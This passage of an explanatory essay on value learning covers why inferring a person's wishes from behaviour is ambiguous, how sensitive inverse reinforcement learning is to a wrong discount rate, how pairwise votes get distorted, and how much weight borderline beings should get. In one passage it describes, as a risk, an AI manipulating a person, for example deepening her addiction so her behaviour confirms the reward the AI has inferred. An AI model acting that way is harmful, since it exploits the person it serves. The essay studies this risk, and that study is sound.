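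Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the backwards pair, because adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible pair turns it into a program for the backwards pair. If that takes 2 bits, the sensible pair is four times as probable, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however long the AI watches. An AI that averaged over the two would still lean towards keeping Nadia healthy, but could never be more than 80% sure that she wanted this.

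The idea that she wants nothing, or wants exactly what she does, could be more damaging. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these pairs are among the simplest, while the sensible pair is probably much longer because it has to specify every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner has to include the size of each effect. If the sensible pair were 100 bits longer, the AI would give it almost no weight.

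That part of the argument is only a conjecture. A planner that follows Nadia's policy whatever she wants has to contain the policy, which covers every situation she could face. The shortest way to write the policy down may be to derive it from her goals and biases, in which case the sensible pair is about as short as any other. The conjecture's reasoning would also cast doubt on using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since one could present a list of everything that ever happens as a law.

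But physicists can tolerate some ambiguity that an AI serving Nadia can't. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict. Two accounts of Nadia's wishes, though, can make the same predictions and still lead an AI to do opposite things. Simplicity may favour the sensible account, but nobody has shown that it does, and the backwards account will never be much more complex.

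People face the same problem and often solve it. Most of Nadia's friends would agree that she would rather be healthy, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and which mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't establish them. Tests of agency also make such assumptions, but they make different ones, so choosing between the tests partly means choosing what counts as a mistake. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes mistakes at a fixed rate. MacDermott and colleagues assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and Kenton and colleagues assume in their main theorem that agents make no mistakes.

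### How wrong can the assumptions be?

A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines what happens when an AI's assumptions about people are slightly wrong. It finds that an AI that correctly assumes people are noisily rational can be wrong about how noisy they are and still rank policies correctly. But if the AI is even slightly wrong about their *discount rate*, the factor γ by which they reduce the value of a reward for each step they have to wait, it may infer a reward function almost unrelated to the real one.

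This happens because behaviour leaves part of the reward function undetermined. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour reveals a reward function only up to a *potential*, a number Φ for each state. Adding

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to someone's reward doesn't change what they do. Suppose Nadia's γ is 0.95 but the AI assumes 0.94, and Φ is 1,000 when she is at home and 0 elsewhere. As far as the AI can tell, a reward function that includes this potential fits her behaviour exactly as well as one without it. But for someone whose γ is 0.95, it adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for every step that ends at home, which could outweigh everything she really cares about.

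An AI that preferred simple rewards probably wouldn't choose such an odd potential, but the theorem shows that her behaviour doesn't rule it out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might solve the problem, provided the real one is still among them.

Judgments about which of two options is better are ambiguous in another way. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people may choose almost at random because the options are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. Suppose people compare each pair of three medicines, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 52 times, A beats C 52 times and B beats C 62 times, perhaps because B and C have labels that are easy to compare. A wins both its comparisons, but the standard statistical model ranks B first because B has 110 wins in total and A has 104.

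Xing found signs of such distortion in people's votes on pairs of language models. The votes contained cycles, which no single score per model can reproduce, and the cycles were too large to be sampling noise. In separate perceptual comparisons, response times and gaze carried information that the choices lacked. An AI could therefore learn more by recording data such as these along with choices, although someone would still have to decide how to interpret a slow answer.

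All these problems would arise even for an AI that served only Nadia, so a fixed list of people doesn't solve them.

### Small weights and large numbers

By a common estimate, about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has a billionth of a person's weight, together they count as

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰

people, which outweighs the roughly eight billion human beings. To keep insects to 1% of the total, the AI would have to give each of them a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹².

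Weights that small are hard to justify if they represent uncertainty about which test is right. An AI that gave a 1% chance to a test on which each insect counts as much as a person would treat the world's insects as equivalent to 10¹⁷ people, over 12 million times the human population.

These totals overstate the practical effect, because a decision rarely affects every insect, and insects' interests can conflict. But if spraying a large field kills a billion insects, an AI that weighted each insect at one billionth of a person would treat the spraying as seriously as one person's death.

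This objection assumes that the AI sums over everything that passes a test. If the AI instead serves a fixed list of people, insects count only as far as those people care about them. The AI could also keep the sum but cap the combined weight of all borderline cases at 1% of the total, however many there are. Either rule could be a moral mistake if insects matter more than it allows, but that is a reason to debate the rule openly rather than let the result depend on how many insects there are.

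### Cases that don't exist yet

Ordinary adults pass so many of the tests because they combine a living body, a memory, plans and an ability to learn. A powerful AI could create things that have some of these features without the others.

Suppose a budget can either support 1,000 people or run a million digital copies of one contented person. Every copy would pass the behavioural tests for agency, but perhaps none would pass the self-maintenance test. This disagreement has no effect today because no such copies exist. If they did, the choice of test would determine how an AI that adds up satisfied wishes spent the whole budget.

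The harder an AI optimises, the more likely it is to end up with cases like this, because it searches for whatever scores best on its own measure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a related result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward function that leaves out some of the features that matter can lead to results that are arbitrarily bad when judged on all of them. Success in ordinary conditions is little reassurance, as the medical example from Bellot and colleagues illustrates.

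The AI might also change people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how an AI could manipulate a person by pushing her into situations where she acts against her own reward function. If the AI has concluded that Nadia wants cigarettes, making her more addicted will produce behaviour that seems to confirm that conclusion.

A fixed list would remove the incentive to mass-produce copies, but it wouldn't settle who counts as Nadia. If the AI alters her until she is content with anything, it isn't clear that she is still the person on the list. If someone copies her, both women may claim her place. If she and her husband merge their minds, the merged mind might deserve one vote or two.

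The list could refer to Nadia's wishes on a particular date, much as Kosoy's protocol does. But people's goals change with their circumstances, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, and an AI that kept serving the wishes Nadia had at thirty might serve her badly at sixty.

Limiting what the AI can do may work better than perfecting the list. If it can't alter, copy or merge minds without permission, the world is more likely to stay close to the cases on which the tests agree. This matters because people can't settle the hard cases later if the AI has already settled them.

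### How much agreement would be enough?

Value learning can be robust to the choice of test even if the tests classify some things differently. By the standard of Skalse and colleagues, it is enough that the tests lead the AI to the same action, or, more loosely, to one that is nearly the best on every test. But this has to hold in every situation the AI could bring about, not just in today's world.

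When the AI serves several people, the tests have to agree on how strongly people want things relative to one another, as well as on what each person wants. In a total such as Oesterheld's, doubling one person's utility function doubles that person's weight. Suppose quiet is worth 2 points to Nadia and music is worth 3 to her neighbour. An AI that maximises the total will allow the music. If another test doubles Nadia's utilities, quiet is worth 4 and the AI will stop the music.

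Before a major decision, an AI could check for this by working out the best action under each test, and ask people whenever the actions differ. In the example with the copies, it would have to ask, because no way of spending the budget is close to the best on both views. Deciding which of the 1,000 people to help first might not raise this conflict.

This check can't catch an error that the tests share. For example, when Nadia chooses between two options, the Bayesian comparison with unrestricted error rates and MEG without its minus sign each give "she wants to be ill" the same score as "she wants to be healthy".
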